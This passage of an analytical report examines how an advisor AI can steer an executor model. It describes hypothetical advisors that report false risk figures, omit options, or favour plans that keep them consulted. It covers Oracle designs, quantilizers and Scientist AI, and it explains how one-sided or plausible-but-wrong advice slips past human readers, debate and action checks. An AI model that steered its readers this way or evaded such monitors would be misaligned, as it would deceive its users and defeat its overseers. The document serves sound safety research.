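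The 24.8-percentage-point difference between the two advisors measures leverage better than the difference between either advisor and no advice. With both advisors, the executor made an attempt, read comments and tried again, so the extra attempt can't explain the gap. The gap also shows that the executor couldn't reliably recognise poor advice about its own calculation. But part of the fall with poor advice may come from the invitation to revise, which can make a model doubt a correct answer regardless of the comments.

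Advice on the wrong subject did no such harm. GPT-4o mini was essentially as accurate on MATH-500 with advisors trained for review length or for students' preferences as it was without advice. GPT-5 mini also showed no loss on mathematics, translation and a coding benchmark when paired with a review-length advisor. These runs resemble those with advice from another case, except that the advisor was trained for a different task. The researchers expect frontier models to be better than weak ones at ignoring irrelevant advice.

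The tax and mathematics results suggest that an executor is better at detecting irrelevant advice than wrong advice, but the tasks and arrangements differ too much for this to be more than a plausible reading. If this is right, random text is too easy a baseline, since the executor may discard it at once. Competent advice from a trusted model is a fairer comparison because the executor is likely to consider it.

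Anthropic says Claude generally treats advice the way the suggested instructions ask, but doesn't report how often. A tester can measure this by planting two kinds of error in otherwise good advice and counting how often the executor follows each. A file in the project would expose the first kind, while nothing in the project would expose the second.

### Goals the executor would not choose

In every result so far, the executor shared the advisor's goal or had no reason to oppose it. GPT-5.2 was already trying to calculate the tax correctly, and Haiku was already looking for the right answer on the web. When advice improves such a score, it helps the executor do what it would have done alone if it had been able to. These results don't show that the same advisor could get the executor to falsify the tax return.

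The reading-level and length experiments go further because their goals are arbitrary. Left alone, the executor wouldn't write a ten-word review of *Frankenstein*, but the advisor could get it to write one, or a 1,000-word review of *Titanic*, depending on the user's name. That meets the definition of control over review length. But the executor had no objection to short reviews, and its instructions told it to follow the guidance. Most software design choices and the choice between two reputable suppliers are probably similar, whereas an executor has reason to object to deleting the backups or sending customer data somewhere the user has forbidden.

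The gap matters because an executor's training and instructions discourage some outcomes and neither encourage nor discourage others. The benchmark scores don't show whether advice that usually succeeds on the neutral choices would succeed 0% or 30% of the time on the discouraged ones.

So a tester should include goals of all three sorts and report them separately. Harmless stand-ins are enough for the opposed goals. For example, the user's instructions might rule out a hosted database while the advisor tries to get the executor to build one containing invented customer records. The tester then compares how often the executor builds it after plain advice and after baseline messages. If the executor never builds it in 300 independent runs with the advisor, the tester can be about 95% confident that the rate for that advisor on those tasks is below 1%. That may be good enough for a choice of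 database, but not for an irreversible action that the executor could take thousands of times a day. The developer would do better to remove the permission for such an action.

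## What the advisor is optimising and what it can know

High leverage doesn't show whether an advisor would steer towards anything on its own, and neither does success in a test that gives it a target. An advisor steers on purpose only if it chooses its advice for the effects, can predict how the executor will respond, and knows enough about the situation to tell which effects it can achieve.

### How to check for deliberate steering

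An advisor's training largely determines whether it selects advice for its effects. *How to Train Your Advisor* rewarded the advisor based on the executor's finished work, which directly favours advice that improves that work. If people instead grade the advice before anyone acts on it, training can encourage flattery, but it doesn't directly reward the advice's later effects.

Training records don't settle what an advisor is optimising. An advisor rewarded for outcomes may have learned only sound engineering, and one rewarded for accuracy may have learned another aim that earned the same scores. A behavioural test can help. The tester saves a task at the point where the advisor thinks design D is best, then tells the advisor that this executor does the opposite of what it reads. An advisor that simply reports its judgement still recommends D, while one that chooses its advice for its effects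 recommends something else to get D built. Many well-meaning models would probably also change their advice, so a change shows that the advisor is choosing advice for its effects, but not that its aim is bad. To learn about the aim, the tester has to see which outcomes the advisor keeps protecting across many tasks.

A tester can check the advisor's predictions by showing it a transcript and two pieces of advice, then asking what the executor will do after each. If the advisor's predictions are no more accurate than guesses based on how often the executor usually takes each action, it probably can't plan its wording around this executor. But an advisor trained on outcomes can do badly on this test and still steer the executor well, because thousands of training runs may have taught it phrases that work for reasons it can't explain.

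The advisor learns about its situation from what the system forwards to it. Anthropic's tool forwards the whole transcript, which may reveal the user's identity, the executor's permissions and whether the task is a test. Withholding some of this offers limited protection. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ranks limits on input below limits on output, because a clever AI can infer a great deal from any question and nobody can calculate how much. The paper gives more weight to resetting the AI after every run, which prevents some kinds of long-term plan.

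An advisor that sees the results of its advice can correct wrong guesses about how the executor responds, which improves its knowledge and its predictions. An assessor should look for these results in later calls, stored notes and further training on old transcripts.

### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for accuracy

Suppose an executor rejects any database migration method with a stated failure risk above 5% and uses an older method that fails 20% of the time instead. A new method has a true failure rate of 8%. If the advisor reports 8%, the executor uses the old method and 80% of runs succeed. If the advisor reports 4%, the executor uses the new method and 92% succeed. Training the advisor on outcomes therefore favours the false figure. Training that penalises the gap between the reported and true risk favours reporting 8%, even though this leads the executor to choose the worse method.

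In this case the lie helps the user, so it would be hard to notice. The same training would favour a false figure that raised the measured score while harming something the score leaves out, such as the privacy of customer data. A developer who rewards accuracy instead gives up some good outcomes but removes the direct incentive to mislead.

Rewarding accuracy can also fail to determine which prediction the advisor makes when the prediction affects the outcome. Suppose the advisor must predict whether the executor will finish a job with design A. The executor abandons A if the advisor predicts failure, and persists and finishes if it predicts success, so either prediction comes true and earns the full reward. Something other than accuracy, perhaps an accident of training, then determines which prediction the advisor makes and therefore what the executor builds.

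### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for an AI that answers questions without having aims of its own. This "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Neither part would be rewarded for changing anything in the world. The proposal is a research plan, and the paper supports its safeguards with arguments rather than test results.

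Bengio and colleagues accept that even such a system affects the world through the people who use its answers. Like Genewein and colleagues, they see an incentive to make the world more predictable if training rewards long-term accuracy. Even a system that only tries to be right on the present question might effectively choose among several self-fulfilling predictions, as in the example of design A. They propose several safeguards:

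- Training uses a fixed set of data and adjusts only the model's own parameters. No real-world result ever feeds into the score.
- Every question must have a single correct probability. This fails if a question assumes something impossible, because the probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), and 0 / 0 can be anything. A hidden aim could use that freedom, so the system should reject such questions.
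- The user can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the loop between a prediction and its own effects.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so the same question produces the same answer each time.
- A second copy estimates whether releasing an answer would cause harm. It can block the answer but can't edit it.

They also argue that the training method works against hidden aims. The system halves a theory's prior weight for each extra bit in its description, so ten bits of added "agentic instructions" cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. Scheming would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions.

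The argument about length is weaker than it looks, and the reason also supports premise 1. A system that predicts people needs a good model of how people pursue goals, and a short addition may be enough to make the system use that model, just as a short message is enough to redirect an executor. A factor of 1,024 is also small compared with how strongly a large body of data can favour one theory over another. The safeguard then depends on the second point, that a hidden aim would spoil the predictions, but an aim that the system rarely acts on might spoil very few. Bengio and colleagues say that this threat needs more research.

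Current advisors have few of these protections. They are language models trained to continue human writing. Bengio and colleagues want to train their full system from scratch, partly because such imitation could carry over human-like agency. An advisor also has memory within a task if it rereads its earlier advice, as Anthropic's does on a second call.

### Whether acting on an answer makes the answerer an agent

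A common objection to such designs is that agency returns as soon as an executor runs the answerer's commands and reports the results. Bengio and colleagues concede much of this. They write that someone could turn their system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next question. They also worry about requests for plans, since picking plans that are likely to succeed can resemble maximising a reward, including the tendency to exploit loopholes in safety rules.

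The best reply is that the objection fails to distinguish the answerer from the pair it forms with the model that acts on its answers. An agent is worrying because it selects its outputs to bring something about, so if people try to prevent the result, it changes its outputs to get around them. A truthful answerer applies a standard that doesn't depend on what the reader will do. It gives the distance to Paris as 340 kilometres whether the reader wants to visit the city or bomb it. The answer has consequences when someone acts on it, but the answerer did not choose it for those consequences.

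The reply works for questions of fact and less well for requests for plans. "Which command is most likely to get this service running?" has a true answer, but finding it means comparing commands by their effects. An executor that types the answer straight into a terminal is therefore running a command chosen for its effects, even if the answerer is optimising only for accuracy. The answerer still differs from an agent, because a truthful answer to this question would not include a trick to get the command past a suspicious executor. That protection disappears if the question becomes "what should I tell the executor so that the service ends up running?", because the answerer then has to optimise the executor's reaction too. Advisors trained on outcomes are in effect answering that second question.

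Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, described a subtler problem in *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky. A planner lists the best ways to reach a goal with the available resources, which include the planner itself. Nearly any plan works better if the planner supervises it, so plans that bring the user back for more advice will rank higher. Armstrong concluded that the AI may have no preferences while its plans "have preferences for using the AI in future". He also noted that a plan achieves nothing if people stop it halfway, so the ranking favours plans that nobody will want to stop until it is too late.

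Some advice to consult the advisor again is harmless, and "Ask me again before you delete the old tables" may be excellent advice. An assessor can count how often the advisor recommends another consultation, compare that with a trusted model's rate on the same tasks, and check whether the extra calls improve the work. If they don't, the excess would be a reason for concern even in an advisor with no aims, because more messages give the advisor more leverage.

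### The counterfactual Oracle

Other researchers have tried to design the reward so that even a system that maximises it has no reason to manipulate its readers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which an Oracle of unlimited intelligence wants to escape from its box, can act only through its answers, and could get out by giving one of them.

Their counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The operators occasionally hide an answer at random, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, and an automatic checker later compares the hidden answer with what happened. In all other cases the Oracle gets nothing and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

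R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question and o is the Oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². If a job is equally likely to take 2 hours or 10, the answer 6 loses 16 points on average, while the answer 2 loses 32. Since the score counts only after an erasure, the best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads it. The Oracle's words can't influence that world, so self-fulfilling predictions bring no reward.

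Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, investors reacted, and the profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. A forecast that accounted for the investors' reaction would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read. Training it this way made those predictions less accurate, but it also meant that the network's score did not depend on how readers behaved.

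As an advisor, such an Oracle would forecast how the executor would do without advice. That forecast is useful as a warning ("this migration will fail") but isn't a recommendation. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to Oracles, drew proposals for getting recommendations from them. In one, the Oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend. When the Oracle's answer is erased, the committee meets, and the checker compares its recommendation with the prediction. The executor also must not consult a second Oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer.

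The method is slow to train because the Oracle learns only from erasures. With an erasure rate of 1%, about 100,000 questions produce 1,000 training examples. An Oracle that predicts other people's recommendations also copies their faults. Commenters on the contest worried that a hostile AI might write some of the text that the Oracle predicts, and that the Oracle would then deliver the hostile message to the present. An advisor that predicts what a stronger model would advise has a more ordinary version of this problem, since it passes on that model's aims.

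The design fails badly if the advisor cares about anything beyond its reward for the episode. Suppose it also places a value v on some later effect that it can achieve only when someone reads its answer, and a manipulative answer would cost it an amount c in accuracy after an erasure. It gains by manipulating if

0.99 × v > 0.01 × c

so the later effect has to matter only 1/99 as much as the lost accuracy. Rare erasures make the Oracle more useful, but they also make it cheaper for an advisor with an outside goal to act on it. Setting a reward doesn't guarantee that training produces a model that cares only about that reward, as one entrant in the contest admitted about a proposal of their own.

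### The low-bandwidth Oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the Oracle to a list L of permitted ones. Its reward depends only on what happens in one episode, from the question to the scoring. For a list of companies whose shares might rise, they give the rule

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of answers on the list and r(o) is the chosen company's actual rank. On a list of five, naming the best company earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

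A developer could apply the same rule to an advisor choosing among five database designs, but ranking them would mean building all five. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a method for choosing research projects that requires less work. The funder backs the project the Oracle names and another drawn at random, and rewards the Oracle according to how much better its choice did. With this method, the developer would need an executor to build only two of the designs in a sandbox.

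People read the answer, so it can still influence the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the Oracle didn't reply. "Which of these five tests will fail?" probably qualifies, but "Which supplier will we end up using?" doesn't, because naming a supplier may be enough to get it chosen.

One proposal is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. This would be a poor rule for an advisor because it would block most good advice, which is longer than "delete the backups". It is safer to let the advisor choose only from a list of tested messages. Five bits are enough to pick one of 32 messages. Under the earlier limit for short messages, that choice can still multiply an outcome's probability by up to 32, but a tester can try all 32 messages on the executor beforehand. However,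 the advisor can never report a problem that nobody put on the list.

The restriction to one episode prevents an Oracle from combining harmless answers into a harmful result. Two five-bit answers can express 1,024 messages, so testing the 32 possible answers one at a time reveals little about the combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke would settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question. That is difficult in a coding task with three calls to the advisor, because nobody knows whether the first advice was good until the executor finishes. If each call selects from a list of 32 options, the three calls also allow 32,768 possible sequences.

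An advisor with goals beyond the episode would accept a lower reward now for a better position later, so the incentive argument fails here too. But the list still limits what the advisor can write, whatever its goals, which makes this design more robust than the counterfactual one. A long episode also weakens the design, because if the operators compute the reward a year after the answer, the highest-scoring answer may be one that leads somebody to corrupt the scoring. An executor that edits its own tests to make them pass would create the same incentive within an afternoon.

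### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits how strongly a system optimises without limiting the length of its messages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The system starts from a source of ordinary actions, sorts them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. For an advisor, the actions are baseline messages from a trusted model.

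Suppose the trusted model is equally likely to write any of 1,000 messages, exactly one of which would lead the executor to delete the backups. The trusted model would then cause a deletion in 0.1% of runs. In the worst case, the harmful message has the highest score, so a system that always sends the highest-scoring message would cause a deletion every time. A quantilizer with q = 1% sends one of the top ten messages at random, so it would cause a deletion in 10% of runs, which is 100 times the baseline rate.

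The general proof is short. Selecting the top fraction q can multiply the probability of a message by at most 1/q, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows:

Q(m) ≤ D(m) / q

Here D(m) is the probability that the trusted model writes message m, and Q(m) is the probability that the quantilizer sends it. If c(m) is the average harm that follows the message and is never negative, multiplying by c(m) and adding up over all messages gives

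expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

With q = 1%, an average loss of $5 per task can rise to at most $500. MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps to such a limit.

The factor of 100 equals the 2^b limit for a 6.6-bit message. The advantage over a 6.6-bit channel is that the advice can still run to 500 tokens, because the trusted model supplies most of the content and the selection adds only 6.6 bits of steering.

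Repeated use weakens the guarantee quickly, because each call can multiply the probability again. The table assumes that baseline messages lead to a deletion in one task in 100,000.

| q | Highest increase per call | Highest deletion rate, one call | Highest deletion rate, three calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1 in 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 1 in 100 | No limit |

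According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A developer can avoid multiplying the risk with each message by sampling complete series of messages and selecting among those. The executor's replies make this awkward, because each candidate series needs its own trial run.

The limit for a single call holds even if the scores come from an untrustworthy advisor, provided that the trusted model writes the candidates and separate software makes the random choice. An advisor with goals beyond the episode could rank the messages to suit itself and still not exceed the factor of 100. But the assumption that the harm of each call stands alone fails, because such an advisor can favour slightly unusual messages call after call until they add up to something that the baseline runs almost never produced.

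The quantilizer will rarely give advice that the trusted model would almost never write, even when that advice is useful. If the trusted model would find the cause of a fault once in 10,000 attempts, selection at q = 1% can raise that to at most one in 100. The same limit applies to disastrous messages. The guarantee also depends on the trusted model being safe on average, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open where a trusted distribution should come from.

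Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car on a hill scored points for being far to the right, when the aim was to reach the finish line quickly. In all three, a system trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw, and the quantilizers outperformed it. A 1% quantilizer also did much better than imitating the human demonstrations on a task with a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The data may explain part of this, since 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can understate an action's value. Without that limit, imitation gives the safer guarantee.

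A rough quantilizer is easy to build with language models, although *Quantilization*, a reference entry on LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. The developer draws 1,000 pieces of advice from a trusted model, scores them and sends one of the top ten. A more common method, best-of-N, sends the highest-scoring of N responses. It can make a message at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, because the message must first appear among the N draws. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case factor as a quantilizer with q = 1%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that best-of-N still exploits errors in the score when the score is reliable only for typical responses, and proposes lowering the scores of unusual ones.

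A related method is already part of standard training. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a trainer that maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and links smaller penalties to more exploitation of the reward. The penalty uses an average over messages (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), so it doesn't cap each message the way a quantilizer does. Raising one message's probability from one in a billion to one in 100, and scaling the others down slightly, makes that message ten million times more likely but adds only about 0.22 bits to the average. A small average penalty therefore doesn't rule out rare, harmful advice.

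Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizer-style limits as too restrictive because they apply to all of an agent's planning and execution. They may be less restrictive when they apply only to an advisor and the executor works as usual. The paper prefers myopic training, in which the model is trained only on what happens within a short horizon. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training, with an overseer's approval as the reward, avoided exploits that take several steps to set up.

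For an advisor, this would mean grading each piece of advice when it arrives, based on whether an overseer expects it to help, and never training the advisor on what the executor did next. The developer would lose the signal from which the advisors in *How to Train Your Advisor* learned which advice works. But an odd-looking message that happened to produce a high score would get no reward unless the overseer could see beforehand why it would help.

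## Checking the advice by reading it

An overseer who approves advice before anyone acts on it has to judge it by reading it. Reading is also the most obvious safeguard for an advisor already in use, and the case for it is strong. A typical piece of advice from Anthropic's tool is a few hundred words long and takes about two minutes to read, and a coding task usually involves two or three pieces. The advisor can affect the outcome only through this text, so a reader who can withhold it can stop anything the advisor tries.

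An agent's internal computation is much harder to inspect than written advice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says researchers can sometimes work out from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, but in other cases they can't. People can read a page of advice without interpreting the advisor's internals, though reading it doesn't reveal the advisor's reasons.

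### Who can read it

With Opus 4.8 as the advisor, Anthropic's tool returns the advice to the customer in plain text. With Opus 5.5, the newest Opus in the December 2026 documentation, it returns an encrypted block that the customer can't read. Anthropic's server decrypts the block for the executor.

Avilla (2026) explains in *Advisor*, a tutorial on Anthropic's developer site, that the readability of the advice is "a property of the advisor model" and follows from an Anthropic policy, which can change without a change to the software interface. Neither the tutorial nor the documentation gives a reason for the policy.

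In the tutorial, a Sonnet 5 executor designs a refund system for a payments company and consults Opus 5 once. The customer sees a marker in place of the advice, but can see when the consultation started and ended, that it produced 2,468 tokens, and that it cost 7 of the session's 21 cents. The token count includes the advisor's reasoning, so it doesn't give the length of the advice.

The executor then follows its instructions to list what it changed because of the advice, such as adding a rule that total refunds can never exceed the original payment. The list is useful, but the customer can't compare it with the advice. The executor could leave out a recommendation it followed, and a list of changes is unlikely to mention an option that the executor stopped considering because of the advice.

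A customer who wants to read the advice can choose an older advisor or build a similar pair from ordinary calls to two models. A customer who keeps the encrypted version can still run the tests with random goals on a simulated pair, and can compare the real executor's work with and without the advisor, because both methods depend on outcomes. Auditing a past incident would be harder. According to the documentation, Anthropic stores nothing after the response, except with certain models, so an investigator might need both the customer's saved block and Anthropic's help decrypting it.

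### Three kinds of harmful advice

Even when advice is written in plain text, a reader can stop it only if they recognise it as harmful. Suppose a company asks an executor to transcribe 10,000 recorded customer calls, and the advisor writes one of the following.

Some advice is openly bad, such as "Put the recordings in a public folder so that the transcription service can fetch them." This would expose the customers' calls to anyone who found the folder. An attentive reader will notice the problem without knowing anything about transcription.

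Advice can be plausible but wrong. Suppose the advisor writes, "Delete each recording after uploading it, to save disk space. The service keeps the original for 90 days." If the service actually keeps only the transcript, the company would lose the calls for good. Reading the advice more carefully won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to look up the service's retention policy, or upload a test file and try to get it back. The information must come from a source other than the advisor, which may only give a second plausible answer if asked whether it is sure.

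An advisor can give true advice selected for its effect. For example, it might write, "This cloud provider supports your file format, has a well-maintained library and needs about 40 lines of code." Every statement is correct, so a reader who verifies them will find nothing wrong. But the advisor has left out a free model that would run on the company's own server and keep the recordings in-house. The reader has to compare the advice with what it omits to find the problem.

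| Kind of advice | Check that finds it | Why the simpler check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Openly bad | Reading | – |
| Plausible but wrong | Independent verification | The text looks like good advice |
| True but selected for its effect | Comparison with the options left out | Every statement passes verification |

Comparison can show that an advisor omitted an option, but not why. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) examines which companies' services seven language models use when they write code. In speech-recognition tasks, more than 78% of the code used Google's services. Nothing suggests that the models were trying to help Google, and the popularity of its services in the training data would be enough to explain the result. An advisor with the same habit would omit the in-house option as reliably as one with a commercial aim, and their advice could be identical.

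An adviser can even steer a choice just by asking questions. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a shopping agent questions the shopper and a second model then chooses a product. After neutral questions, the second model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases, the 16 where it was the best option. After questions that favoured the sponsored product, the model chose it in 28. All 12 extra choices were worse for the shopper, although every choice stayed within the budget. One narrow measure could miss the bias, but judging whether the whole exchange had covered what mattered revealed it.

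An easy way to make the comparison is to ask the model for it. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had language models act as travel assistants and told them that certain airlines were sponsors. The models then chose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and a similar one at $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

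This was an easy case, because the model already had both flights and any sensible table would include the price. In the transcription example, the table would need a row for the in-house model and a column for who holds the recordings. An advisor that left these out of its advice could also leave them out of its table. It would be safer to give the task to a different model, without the advice, and ask it which options exist.

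### What a 5% chance of detection achieves

Suppose a reader catches each harmful message with probability d, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one of n messages is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If d is 5% and a plan takes 20 messages, the reader has a 64% chance of catching at least one. If the plan takes only one message, the chance is 5%.

So reading protects much better against sustained steering than against one decisive recommendation, and if premise 1 is right, one recommendation is often enough.

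Even the 64% overstates the protection. After ten messages, the chance that the reader has caught anything is only 40%, and some of the harm may already have happened. The calculation also assumes that the chance of catching each message is independent of the others. If all 20 messages recommend the same provider in the same reasonable tone, a reader who sees nothing wrong with the first will probably see nothing wrong with the rest, and the chance of catching any could stay close to 5%.

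False alarms are also a problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 pieces of advice are harmful, and the reader wrongly objects to 1% of the harmless ones, or about 100. A reader who catches 5% of the harmful ones would have, on average, about 200 false alarms for each real case. Even a reader who catches all ten would have ten false alarms for each real case, and investigating the false alarms at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours. Blocking everything the reader objects to would save that time but lose about 100 good pieces of advice.

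The ratio improves if the reader concentrates on advice about consequential steps. If 500 of the 10,000 pieces concern such steps, and these include all the harmful ones, the reader raises about five false alarms instead of 100. This doesn't work as well for one-sided advice. Nearly all advice omits something, so a reader who objects to every omission will object to nearly everything. Only omitted facts that would have changed the decision are worth an objection.

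### How well people and weaker models judge a stronger model

The 5% is an assumption, and a careful reader might do far better. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to expect readers can rely on the advisor's own explanation.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a stronger model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and explain its answers. A weaker model then judged whether each answer was right. The stronger model defended answers it had chosen itself, so its errors were not deliberate. Its explanations made the weaker model more likely to agree with it, whether the answer was right or wrong.

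They then added a critic, another copy of the stronger model, which agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing. In the other two pairings the critic didn't help, because it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking of its own when it had a critic. One small OpenAI model worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

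An independent critique therefore seems a useful addition to reading the advice and takes little extra effort, as long as the reader checks the objection instead of assuming it is right. It is less reassuring if the advisor has an aim of its own, because a second copy of the same model might share that aim.

People did no better when a model argued for an assigned answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for an assigned statement, which was sometimes the false one. Participants were right 51.25% of the time before the argument and 48.75% after it, both close to chance. When two copies of the model argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

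The improvement is statistically significant, but the comparison between the two conditions is weaker than it looks. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 80 and 92 people, and the group that heard both sides started ten points lower. The nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be due to chance in groups of that size.

The result for a model reader is more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 84.4% of the time on its own and 76.6% after reading a single advisor's arguments, which led it to abandon some correct answers. Reading both sides didn't clearly help it either. A developer could record the model's own answer before showing it the advice, then have someone examine the cases where the advice changed that answer.

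*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the same pattern for claims about Covid and the climate. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judged more accurately after a single advisor argued for the correct answer, and significantly less accurately after one argued for the wrong answer. Strong and weak advisors swayed the Qwen model equally easily.

It therefore seems unwise to save money by having a small model read a large model's advice. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), seven models tried to persuade one another. The weaker models were easier to persuade, and the persuader's ability mattered less. Models that reasoned before answering were generally more resistant. Adding more readers of the same kind may not help much. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy when they enlarged panels of model judges from three to seven, probably because copies of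 one model tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models.

These experiments mostly test whether a reader can recognise a wrong answer. The best evidence on true but one-sided advice comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

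Only 22.3% of the people who used that chatbot reported noticing any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted, so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious. Telling people about the promotion in advance and labelling the sponsored books made them better at identifying it, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

Another condition gives some support for checking advice by reading it. When the chatbot's instructions also told it to hide its intent, even fewer people noticed, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. Relative to the 20% expected by chance, concealment halved the chatbot's influence. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) anticipates this trade-off, in which more aggressive persuasion is easier to catch but achieves more if nobody catches it. Even a reader who rarely catches anything may therefore limit what an advisor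 can do, if the advisor has to be subtle to avoid being caught. But the participants were shoppers, and nobody had asked them to look for manipulation. A reviewer asked to look for it should do better, though it isn't clear by how much.

An assessor can measure this for a particular reader by planting all three kinds of harmful advice among ordinary advice, then counting catches and false alarms. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* recommends questions that are too hard for the reader to answer unaided, since otherwise the test measures what the reader already knows. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) adds a control for judges of answers about images by attaching generic or unrelated explanations to some answers. If a reader accepts bad advice as readily with an empty explanation as with a detailed one, the mere presence of an explanation is persuading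 it.

### Reading the advice or checking the actions

A developer can also check what the executor tries to do instead of checking the advice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user to approve individual actions. An automatic check now reviews them by default on most plans and blocks those that look destructive or send data where it shouldn't go.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this check with human approval. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as low as the rate in the calculation above. These commands were openly bad, so catching them required only the easiest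 of the three kinds of check. The testers most likely missed them because they had stopped reading.

Anthropic has a stake in the result, and testers in an artificial environment may care less than people working on their own projects. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the automatic check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Boredom may be less of a problem when people review advice. Claude Code users reject 3% of its requests to take single actions but 39% of the plans it shows them. This suggests that people read the plans, though it doesn't show whether they reject the right ones. Advice resembles a plan, and it arrives far less often than requests for single actions.

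Unlike reading advice, checking actions works even when the advice is encrypted, and it covers harm from any source, including the executor's own mistakes. The check can also exclude the agent's arguments. besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that auto mode's check receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier tool calls. A persuasive case for deleting the recordings would therefore have little chance of affecting the decision. According to the same article, the check wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of a small set of overreaching actions.

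The check does much worse when the danger depends on what the user wanted. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on server-administration tasks with instructions that were often vague. The check missed 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that exceeded what the user had authorised. It also blocked about a fifth of the acceptable actions.

In the transcription example, a check on actions would probably stop the executor from making the recordings public. It might also block the deletion simply because deletion is irreversible, without anyone checking whether the service keeps the originals. But if the company allows uploads to the cloud provider, the one-sided recommendation leads only to permitted actions. The executor installs a library, writes 40 lines of code and sends the files. The company would learn about the in-house option only if someone compared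 the alternatives, which is easiest to do when the advice arrives.

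## Rewording and shortening the advice

Reading the advice protects only against problems the reader recognises. A developer can also change the advice without judging it, either by having another model reword it or by limiting how much the advisor can send. How much either method helps depends on whether the advisor's influence comes from its phrasing or what it recommends.

### Separating meaning from wording

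With a paraphraser between the two models, each piece of advice goes through four steps.

1. The executor asks for advice and the advisor writes it.
2. The developer's software sends the text to the paraphraser, with an instruction to restate it in new words and keep the meaning.
3. The software gives the executor the restatement and stores the original in a log.
4. Later requests contain only the restatement, so the executor never sees the original wording.

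Anthropic's advisor tool doesn't let developers paraphrase the advice on its way to the executor. Anthropic runs the advisor and the executor within a single request, so the executor has usually read the advice before the developer receives it. A developer who wants a paraphraser has to call the two models separately and pay for a third call each time to reword the advice.
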